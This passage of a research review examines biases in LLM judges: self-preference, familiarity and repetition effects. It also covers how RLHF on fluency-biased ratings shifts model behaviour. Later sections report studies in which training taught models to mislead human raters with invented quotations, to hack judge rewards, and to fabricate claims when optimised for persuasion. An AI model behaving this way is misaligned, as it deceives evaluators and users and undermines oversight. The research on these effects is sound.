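Experiments on repetition are closer to those on people, because researchers can ask a model how true a statement is. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 people with 1,000 simulated participants run on GPT-3. Both groups rated 32 statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance on a six-point scale, then did the same for a second set of 32, half of which came from the first set. GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so the second prompt listed the earlier statements and GPT-3's ratings of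 them.

Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3 when the first rating was for something other than truth. It did not raise ratings of interest, sentiment or importance in either group. It also did not raise truth ratings when the first rating was for truth, which matches the earlier finding that judging truth at first exposure protects people from this effect for a while.

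Newer models do not behave consistently. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, gave the same 100 statements to four small models playing the part of social media users. Each model read five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed, and then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for repeated statements:

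| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Only Gemma's ratings both rose a lot with repetition and rose most for truth. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, but its importance ratings rose even more, so repetition seems to have made it rate statements higher in general. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change reliably, and Llama's rose only a little. The other posts in the feeds also affected the ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for 25 per cent of the variation, about as much as differences between the statements.

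A judge could encounter the same kind of repetition if it graded many answers in one long conversation and several of them repeated a false claim. The effect on its verdicts would depend on the model, and these experiments collected ratings of single statements rather than choices between answers.

### Perplexity and felt ease

Repetition and common wording affect perplexity much as they affect how easy text feels to process. The preferences also look similar, since both people and several model judges favour predictable answers. But most studies of model judges asked them which answer was better, and there is much less evidence about what models accept as true.

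Human raters and model judges are less alike in how they reach a verdict. People can notice that a text feels easy to read and discount that feeling. Perplexity is a number that a tester calculates from a model's probabilities, and none of these studies shows that a judge uses it to reach a verdict. The judge may respond to something that tends to accompany low perplexity, such as coherence or a familiar style. Awuni and colleagues point out that a direct test would have to change predictability while keeping quality fixed.

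The repetition experiments suggest that predictability alone is not enough to make a model rate a statement as truer. A language model can normally predict text much more easily if the text has already appeared in the prompt, so repetition probably lowered the statements' perplexity for all four models. Yet truth ratings rose substantially in only two of them. Aktepe and Heck found a similar mismatch in people between reading speed and belief.

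## Separating familiarity from self-recognition and quality

Wataoka and colleagues attributed judges' preference for their own answers to low perplexity, but other causes can lead to the same verdict. Suppose a model answers the lightning question with the proverb and later, as a judge, prefers that answer to another model's true one. The wording may be predictable to it, or it may recognise its own work. It may also have picked the false answer by chance because it couldn't tell which was right. On another question, its own answer might be better.

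Each explanation makes a prediction that a tester can check with a suitable comparison:

| Explanation | Prediction | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own answer is better | The judge stops favouring its answer when that answer is wrong | Use questions with checkable answers |
| The judge is unsure and errs at random | The judge picks another model's wrong answer just as often | Replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's |
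| The judge recognises its own work | The verdict depends on who the judge takes the author to be | Change the stated author and keep the text |
| The judge's own text is familiar to it | Equally predictable text by other models does just as well | Compare answers with similar perplexity |
| Models share a taste for model-written text | Other models favour the answer just as much | Have every model judge every model's text |

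### Better answers and harmful self-preference

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this explains self-preference. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (the MMLU benchmark) and short programming tasks, all of which have checkable answers.

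Chen and colleagues call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is the correct one, and harmful when the judge favours its own wrong answer over a correct one. They used pairs with exactly one correct answer to calculate two figures:

legitimate share = correct own answers the judge chose / all own answers the judge chose

harmful rate = wrong own answers the judge chose / all pairs in which its own answer was wrong

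On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97 per cent, meaning that 97 per cent of the times it chose its own answer, that answer was correct. But it also had a harmful rate of 86 per cent, meaning that when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86 per cent of the time. Both figures can be high because a strong model is rarely wrong. As an invented example, suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and the judge chooses it in 940 of those. In the other 40 pairs its own answer is wrong, and it chooses it in 34. Its harmful rate is then 34 out of 40, or 85 per cent, while its legitimate share is 940 out of 974, or 97 per cent.

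The legitimate share therefore depends on the opponents. If the same judge faced stronger models and its own answer was wrong in half the pairs, its legitimate share would fall to about 54 per cent, even if it judged in the same way. A project that uses a model to grade stronger models should look at the harmful rate instead.

Models that solved more of the tasks were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. But they also tended to have higher harmful rates, especially on maths and MMLU. This may be partly because strong models fail mainly on hard questions, where a wrong answer is also hard to spot. A judge may also repeat the mistake that led it to the wrong answer. Neither explanation requires the judge to favour a text because it wrote it.

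### Errors by an uncertain judge

A harmful rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge would have chosen a wrong answer that it had not written. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They kept the better answer on the other side the same, and calculated

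excess = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer

They applied this control to four earlier sets of experiments. On tasks without a checkable answer, "wrong" means that other models had judged the answer to be the worse of the two. Some of the results were:

| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
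| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Maths | 48.1% | −1.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 37.6% | 9.1 points |

Llama 3.1 8B chose wrong MMLU answers about 35 per cent of the time whether or not it had written them, so authorship explains almost none of its apparent self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62 per cent of the time and other models' about 43 per cent. Its extra preference for its own wrong answers in maths is less certain, because the estimate comes from only 20 questions.

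Roytburg and colleagues conclude that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6 per cent of measured self-preference. That figure matches the average of the reductions in self-preference they list for 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding news summaries. In 16 of the 50, the reduction exceeds 100 per cent because the judge chose other models' wrong answers more often than its own. Counting those as 100 per cent would lower the average only to about 85 per cent. But judges differ widely, and on MMLU, 7 of 11 still favoured their own wrong answers by a statistically significant margin.

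The control produced the smallest average reduction, 68 per cent, on TruthfulQA. Its questions test whether models repeat common misconceptions, and it is the task most like the lightning example. However, the correct labels came from a majority vote of three other models, which could share a misconception.

"Uncertainty" also covers more than random guessing. The control removes anything that makes a judge choose wrong answers regardless of author, which could include smooth wording. If a judge chose the lightning proverb because it was easy to predict, it would probably do so whether it or another model had written it, and the subtraction would cancel the effect. The 89.6 per cent could therefore include some familiarity bias. So could the excess, because a judge's own wrong answer is probably more predictable to it than the substitute.

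Agreement with the judge's own conclusion is a less likely cause of the excess. When Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar, though less precise.

The studies differ on whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned at length before their verdict. Roytburg and colleagues used the substitute answers as a control and found inconsistent effects, with Qwen models often favouring their own wrong answers more after reasoning. Their tests also differed, since Chen and colleagues included models trained to reason at length, while Roytburg and colleagues asked ordinary assistant models to think step by step.

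### Recognition

The idea that model judges favour their own work because they recognise it comes largely from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, they had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified theirs more than 90 per cent of the time, and the better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

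Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. Both prompts asked for a choice between two summaries, so a model trained to pick its own summary when asked which one it wrote might also pick it when asked which one it prefers. They also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. The swap had no clear effect on these models on the other dataset, or on Llama 2 on either dataset.

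The case weakened further when Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the summary experiment with their control. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than other models' inferior summaries.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how authorship labels affect LLM judges. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a pool of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as an event or a character, and had each model repeatedly select 20 that would work together in a story. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Since every selection drew on the same sentences, the judges could not tell from the wording which model had made it.

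Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models made better selections, and some judges were more generous. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for both, the advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that had given nearly every selection the same few scores. An alternative analysis that kept all ten judges also found no significant self-preference on average, but it showed large differences between judges, so some may still have favored or disfavored their own selections.

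In the second experiment, the prompt described each selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, and half of these descriptions were false. Selections labelled "your own" scored 0.43 points higher on average than those labelled as another model's. The selection's true source changed the average score by only 0.02 points. Six judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

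This is good evidence that a judge's belief about authorship can change its verdict, since the selections were identical under both labels. The effect was smaller and less uniform when Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals. The label "your own" raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Chae and colleagues also argue that the unlabelled results count against familiarity. Each model tended to choose similar elements, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. A judge's own selections should therefore have been the most familiar to it, yet it did not favour them. This argument applies to familiar ideas but hardly to familiar wording, because every judge read sentences from the same pool. A judge could show no preference for the story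 elements it usually chooses and still prefer prose that it can easily predict.

### Familiarity when judges use rubrics

Many benchmarks now have a judge check an answer against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, instead of choosing the better of two answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on three kinds of rubric. A program can check each criterion for instruction-following (such as "no commas") and for code. The criteria for medical conversations include matters of opinion such as tone, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference.

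They measured how often a judge passes an answer on criteria that it fails:

overestimation rate = failed criteria the judge marked as met / all criteria the answer failed

overestimation ratio = judge's rate for its own answers / its average rate for answers by unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient towards itself and others. GPT-5's own programs failed 337 tests, and as a judge it marked 128 of these as passed, a rate of 38 per cent. Its average rate for unrelated models was 1.9 per cent, so its ratio was 20. The results for six of the judges show how much the ratio varied:

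| Judge | Instructions | Code | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

GPT-5's ratio on instructions is very uncertain (interval 0.48 to 2.53) because its own answers failed only 32 criteria. On the medical rubrics, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than the reference did, after adjustment for its general leniency. Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own medical answers than with other models' answers.

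GPT-5 writes better code than most of the other models, so its mistakes may be harder to find. Pombal and colleagues dealt with this by comparing GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. Its ratio was still between 5 and 12, depending on the other model, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. But a judge that misunderstood a task when writing a program may misunderstand it the same way when checking the program, and would then overrate its own code without recognising it or finding it familiar.

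To test familiarity, Pombal and colleagues measured how predictable every answer was to each of nine open judges and sorted the answers into quarters by predictability. If familiarity were the whole explanation, judges would be no more lenient towards their own answers than towards equally predictable answers by others. In the most predictable quarter, the overestimation ratio was 1.48 on code (interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on medical conversations (1.01 to 1.06) and 0.94 on instructions (0.89 to 1.03). The other quarters are uninformative because few of the judges' own answers were in them.

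Familiarity therefore does not explain all of the self-preference on code. It could still explain part of it, since a judge's own answers may be more predictable than the others in the same quarter. The analysis also leaves out GPT-5, whose token probabilities Pombal and colleagues could not obtain.

Recognition separated the results more clearly. The ratio was 1.88 when the nine judges said a program was their own work and 0.72 when they failed to recognise their own program. On medical conversations, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. This pattern does not establish that recognition is the cause, since a judge might attribute a program to itself because it finds nothing wrong with it. The label experiments avoid this problem by telling the judge who the author is.

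The ratio also varied with answer length. On code, it was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers and 5.32 for the longest quarter, perhaps because long programs are harder to check.

Researchers can also test for familiarity by removing differences in style. According to Żatuchin, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reported that self-preference fell by a third to a half when researchers rewrote both answers in the same style. This suggests that much of the effect comes from style, but rewriting removes both familiar phrasing and clues to authorship, so it can't separate familiarity from self-recognition.

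Pombal and colleagues also found that a majority vote of five judges reduced the overestimation ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18 but brought no clear improvement on instructions. Voting can't remove errors that the judges share, and they agreed more often than chance would predict even on criteria that every model had failed, where any disagreement meant that some judge was wrong. Higher reasoning effort made GPT-5 slightly more accurate on instructions but didn't reduce its self-preference. Its ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, a negligible change given the wide intervals.

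### A shared taste for model-written text

A model judge may favour its own answer over a person's because it prefers the way language models write in general. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two products, scientific papers or films. The two options in each pair were actually the same item, described once by a person and once by a model. For products, the model wrote its description from a list of facts extracted from the human one, so that both writers had the same information. Research assistants chose between the same pairs without knowing who had written each description.

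| Item described | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-3.5's text | Models choosing GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Models chose model-written text more often than people did in every comparison except films described by GPT-3.5. The gap is very large for products, but the human figures come from only 13 human assistants, six for each kind of item. People's preferences are also an imperfect standard of quality. Yu (2025) noted in the letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the texts had no explicit authorship labels, so the preference may not come from recognising that a model had written them.

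Because the five models that wrote the descriptions were also the judges, the data can show whether each model favoured its own text beyond this general preference. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, arranged the results in a grid for each kind of item, with one row per writer and one column per judge. He then calculated

own-model extra = average share of choices when writer and judge are the same model − average share when they are different models

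Each model judges its own text in one cell, and all models appear equally often in the other cells. If every judge rates one model's text highly, or one judge rates all model-written text highly, the average for self-judged text and the average for the other cells rise by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change.

For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8 per cent of the time and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5 per cent of the time, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The difference was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 points for films. Across all three, it was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin also recalculated the overall difference for each of the 120 ways of matching judges to writers. Seventeen gave a difference at least as large, so chance could easily explain the result.

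The analysis would very probably have detected an extra 5 percentage points, but it can't rule out an extra of less than about 4. This matters for familiarity because the analysis could have missed an effect of predictability as small as the one Awuni and colleagues estimated. Żatuchin used Laurito and colleagues' public data, and the analysis includes no models newer than 2024. He discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

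Preference for the first or second option also distorted some individual results. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position for 72 per cent of its own product descriptions, compared with 26 per cent of those by other models. This made it appear biased against its own text by 19.5 percentage points. When Żatuchin counted only items on which the model made the same choice in both orders, the difference became 1.9 points in favour of its own text.

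The own-model extra was much larger, at 0.148, on a different task. Żatuchin applied the same calculation to *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan and colleagues, 2024), in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one passage written by a model. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question usually repeats what the model already believes. A model that wrote that lightning never strikes twice could later rely on that passage because it agrees with the claim, even if it does not recognise the passage or prefer its style.

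Both of these analyses cover only older models, but current ones can still produce worse work than a person. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of such tests, on work that Epoch AI does regularly. A model that preferred its own output to better human work on tasks like these would show harmful self-preference. But the same result would occur if models in general preferred model-written work, and a comparison with human work alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A tester could separate them by also having the models compare the same human work with another model's output of similar quality to their own.

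### Explanations by setting

On questions with checkable answers, quality explains most of a strong judge's preference for its own answers. When the judge's answer is wrong, ordinary error can explain the preference in many small judges, but not in Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, which still favour their own wrong answers by 19 and 23 percentage points after the control. Either recognition or familiarity could explain the remaining preference.

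When models grade code, self-recognition fits the results better than familiarity does. Judges still favor their own programs among highly predictable answers, and the preference is concentrated in programs they identify as their own. However, a judge that misunderstands the task the same way when writing and grading could produce much the same pattern. A tester could check for this by having the judge grade another model's program that contains the same error.

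Some systems label the work with its author, for example when a model reviews and revises its own draft. The experiments by Chae and colleagues suggest that this label can affect the score even if the judge could not have recognised the work without it. Removing the label is a simple precaution, but the judge may still recognise the style.

For product descriptions and similar prose, a preference shared across models explains far more than any preference a judge has for its own text. Familiarity could still cause that shared preference, because similar text is likely to be predictable to models trained on similar material. If so, switching to a judge from another developer would leave most of the preference in place.

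## What training does with ratings that reward fluency

Training uses thousands of comparisons to change how often a model writes each kind of answer, so a preference for smooth wording in those comparisons can change how the model writes. Under ideal conditions, we can use algebra to calculate how far a given bias would shift the model. Several experiments have trained models on flawed rewards and checked whether their answers became less accurate, but none varied fluency alone.

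### How the bias enters the model

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues work out what RLHF does with ratings that contain typicality bias. They start from the ideal trade-off between reward and drift, under which an answer's trained probability is proportional to its starting probability p multiplied by exp(reward/β). They then substitute their equation for ratings, in which the reward is the answer's true quality, plus α log p, plus noise ε that depends only on the prompt:

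trained probability ∝ p × exp((r_true + α log p + ε) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each part of the reward becomes a separate factor. The typicality part, exp((α/β) × log p), is the same as p^(α/β). The noise multiplies the probability of every answer to the prompt by the same amount, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Multiplying p by p^(α/β) then gives

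trained probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true/β)

If α is zero, the power is 1 and only quality changes the probabilities. If α equals β, the power is 2, so training also squares the starting probabilities. Suppose a model tells three equally good jokes 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. Squaring and rescaling changes this to 78, 20 and 2 per cent. When many answers are equally good, training favours the more typical ones. Zhang and colleagues use this result to explain mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to give the same few answers repeatedly.

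Mode collapse alone doesn't show that raters had this bias. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes both the loss of variety and the excess weight on majority opinions to the drift penalty. It proposes separating the part of the penalty that rewards variety from the part that keeps the model close to its starting point, so that developers can adjust them independently.

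The derivation also assumes that the drift penalty and typicality use p from the same model. In practice, the drift penalty usually measures change from a starting model that has already learned to answer questions, while typicality is measured with the base model. The formula then becomes starting probability × base probability^(α/β) × exp(r_true/β), which still favours text that is probable under the base model.

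### A smooth falsehood against an awkward truth

Zhang and colleagues apply their formula to variety, not to truth. Extending it to truth is an inference, which treats the difference in r_true as c, the points a grader gives for correctness. With one false and one true answer, the odds that the trained model gives the false one are

odds of false = (starting odds of false)^(1 + α/β) × exp(−c/β)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model writes "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" three times as often as the awkward true answer, and that c is 1. The false answer's share is then 75 per cent before training. Its share afterwards depends on both α and β:

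| α | Grader's lead for the true answer | False share if β = 0.5 | False share if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 points | 29% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 points | 55% | 3% |
| 1 | −0.10 points | 79% | 89% |

The middle row shows that a model can give the false answer more often than the true one even when its grader prefers the true one. At an α of 0.5, the false answer gets 0.55 points for being more predictable (0.5 × ln 3), which is less than the true answer gets for being correct. The grader would therefore choose the true answer in 61 per cent of direct comparisons. But at a β of 0.5, this lead is too small to overcome the starting model's tendency to give the false answer, and the trained model still gives it 55 per cent of the time.

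The grader starts to prefer the falsehood when α × ln 3 exceeds 1, that is, when α exceeds about 0.91. This is the same condition as f exceeding c, because the grader gives α × ln 3 points for ease. A smaller β makes training follow the grader's preference more closely, which helps below this threshold and makes the model worse above it.

Both situations could arise in the same training run. Raters may have a large c for questions they know about and a small c for questions where misconceptions are common, so optimising harder could make the model more accurate on the first kind and less accurate on the second. Average accuracy might still rise and hide this decline.

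A real model can also state the truth smoothly, an option the example leaves out. Suppose the starting model writes "Yes. Lightning often strikes the same place twice" twice as often as the awkward version. The false answer's share is then 50 per cent before training. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.1, the setting that gave 89 per cent in the table, training lowers it to 0.4 per cent, because the smooth true answer earns points for both correctness and ease.

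Rewarding fluency is therefore most dangerous when the truth has no familiar wording. When there are many possible answers, the grader rates a falsehood above every true answer only if the starting model gives it more than exp(c/α) times the probability of the most probable true answer. If c and α are both 1, that ratio is about 2.7. Misconceptions with a fixed, popular phrasing are more likely to exceed it than ordinary errors.

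### Using a measured bias in the formula

The published estimates of α are per-token figures, so they can't go straight into this formula. If both lightning answers were ten tokens long, odds of three to one would mean a gap of 0.11 per token, which is worth 0.06 points at an α of 0.57. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give 0.63 points, which is ten times too high.

For answers of equal length n, a per-token estimate of α fits the formula if the exponent becomes 1 + α/(nβ). Alternatively, one can calculate how much the perplexities of two answers must differ for ease to outweigh truth. With an α of 0.57 and a c of 1, the true answer's perplexity would have to be about 5.8 times the false one's. If c were only 0.38, the value implied by the crowdworkers' choices in Wu and Aji's experiment, about twice the perplexity would be enough. These figures are rough because the estimate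 of α concerned helpfulness, and α and c come from different raters and tasks.

Real training also falls short of the ideal the formula describes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which applies the same kind of calculation to shifts in raters' condition, notes that the actual change depends on the model's capacity, the optimisation procedure and how reward varies across the model's answers. The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

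### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. In the original lightning pair, if the reward model scores the true answer even slightly higher, best-of-N returns the false one only when all N samples are false. With four samples, that happens 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴). If the false answer scores slightly higher, best-of-N returns it whenever at least one of the four samples is false, which happens 99.6 per cent of the time.

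When a model can give many different answers and no scores are tied, best-of-N multiplies the probability of each answer by N × U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher. For N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The result therefore depends on the very highest-scoring answers. Even if a reward model scores true answers higher on average, best-of-N could still select a falsehood if a few exceptionally fluent falsehoods score highest.

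Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a related bias, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that weak optimisation increases this agreement if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average. Under strong optimisation, a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the effect. They also show that training has little agreement to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief.

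They then tested the prediction on real reward models. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Best-of-N increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. The experiment shows that a reward model can fall on different sides of the threshold for different questions, though it didn't involve fluency.

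### Training that made errors more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment on human raters and RLHF. The experiment used small models of the time to test whether training made answers more correct or only more convincing. In the first task, a version of the QuALITY reading test, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem from the APPS programming benchmark.

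For the reading task, they trained the model against two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They had noticed that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

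The raters were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training. Wen and colleagues selected 250 questions for each dataset, with these results:

| | Reading, Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
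|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after training | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, raters judging the trained model's answers were wrong more than half the time. Less effort doesn't explain these errors, because the readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

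Wen and colleagues also trained models on an always accurate reward, which gave credit only for the correct choice or for a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less than under the flawed rewards. In the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing because the reward did not encourage better ones, and raters often said they were unsure. This comparison suggests the flawed rewards caused most of the increase in misleading answers.

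The study does not show that fluency misled the raters. After training, the reading model invented more believable quotations and statistics and stopped contradicting itself mid-argument. A consistent argument is easier to follow, but it also looks better supported, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. The programming results are evidence against fluency as the explanation. Wrong programs became harder to read after training, with more complex logic and fewer helper functions, yet raters approved them more often. Raters couldn't follow the code, so they relied on tests that the programs had become better at passing.

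### The disputed replication

A later re-examination casts doubt on how much the study shows about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task received only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, without the story. The model being trained was given a story cut so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

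They then repeated the training with the Arena reward, giving the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original set-up. To check whether the newer model accounted for the gain, they kept it but again withheld the story from the reward model and cut it short for the model being trained. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the cut stories don't fully explain the original result.

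The original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human raters often can't check a long source either. That defence has some merit, but a reward model without access to the story has a c close to zero, so any preference for plausible or smooth arguments decides the score. The experiment shows what can happen when the reward contains almost no information about truth. It is much weaker evidence about RLHF with raters who can check the answers.

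Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The raters in the original study did have the story, so the finding that the trained model misled them still stands. The programming result is also less affected. However, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

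### Training on a model judge's verdicts

Recent experiments with model judges also show that approval can rise without accuracy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), small models trained on problems with checkable answers, with a judge's acceptance as the reward. At one point the judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A model with 1.5 billion parameters showed no clear gain in accuracy over 150 training steps. When the reward was based on the correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points (interval 1.3 to 9.6). A smaller model did not clearly improve under either reward, so the judge may not have been what limited that model.

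*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on judges that gave verdicts without reasoning led to severe reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better. Models trained on reasoning judges earned higher scores from a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. But that judge is also a language model, so exploiting a weakness it shares with the training judge would look like real improvement.

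Some developers skip the reward model and simply train on answers that a judge has scored highly. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested what happens when those answers have features that may sway a judge, such as needless length, elaborate wording or an agreeable tone. They took good answers to 50 questions and had GPT-4o add one such feature at a time, revising each version to keep its score high. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on either the clean answers or the highest-scoring altered ones, and had two judges score its answers to 92 other questions from 1 to 10:

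| Training answers | Score from GPT-4o | Score from JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 50 clean answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 altered answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |

GPT-4o rated the model trained on clean answers higher, while JudgeLM, an open model built for judging, rated the one trained on altered answers slightly higher. A developer who used only JudgeLM would have concluded that the altered answers were better for training. On a set of difficult science questions, both judges gave higher scores to the model trained on clean answers.

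The evidence is thin because the differences are small and came from a single model trained on very few examples. When Gao and colleagues added 1,000 ordinary training examples, GPT-4o's preference for the clean set disappeared. The experiment also measured the outcome by a judge's score rather than by counting errors. Some versions of the answers contained added factual errors, but GPT-4o gave these an average score of only 4.00, compared with 9.12 for clean answers, so few of them were probably among the highest-scoring answers used for training. The experiment therefore tests whether a model learns a judge's style preferences but hardly tests whether it learns falsehoods.

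### Training for persuasion

Rewarding a model directly for changing beliefs can increase its false claims, even when nobody asks for them. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), two Qwen3 models earned reward only for how far they shifted a receiver's beliefs. With a stubborn receiver, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. On test cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also used more coercive language, such as urging the receiver to update their belief, which differs from making a claim easier to process.

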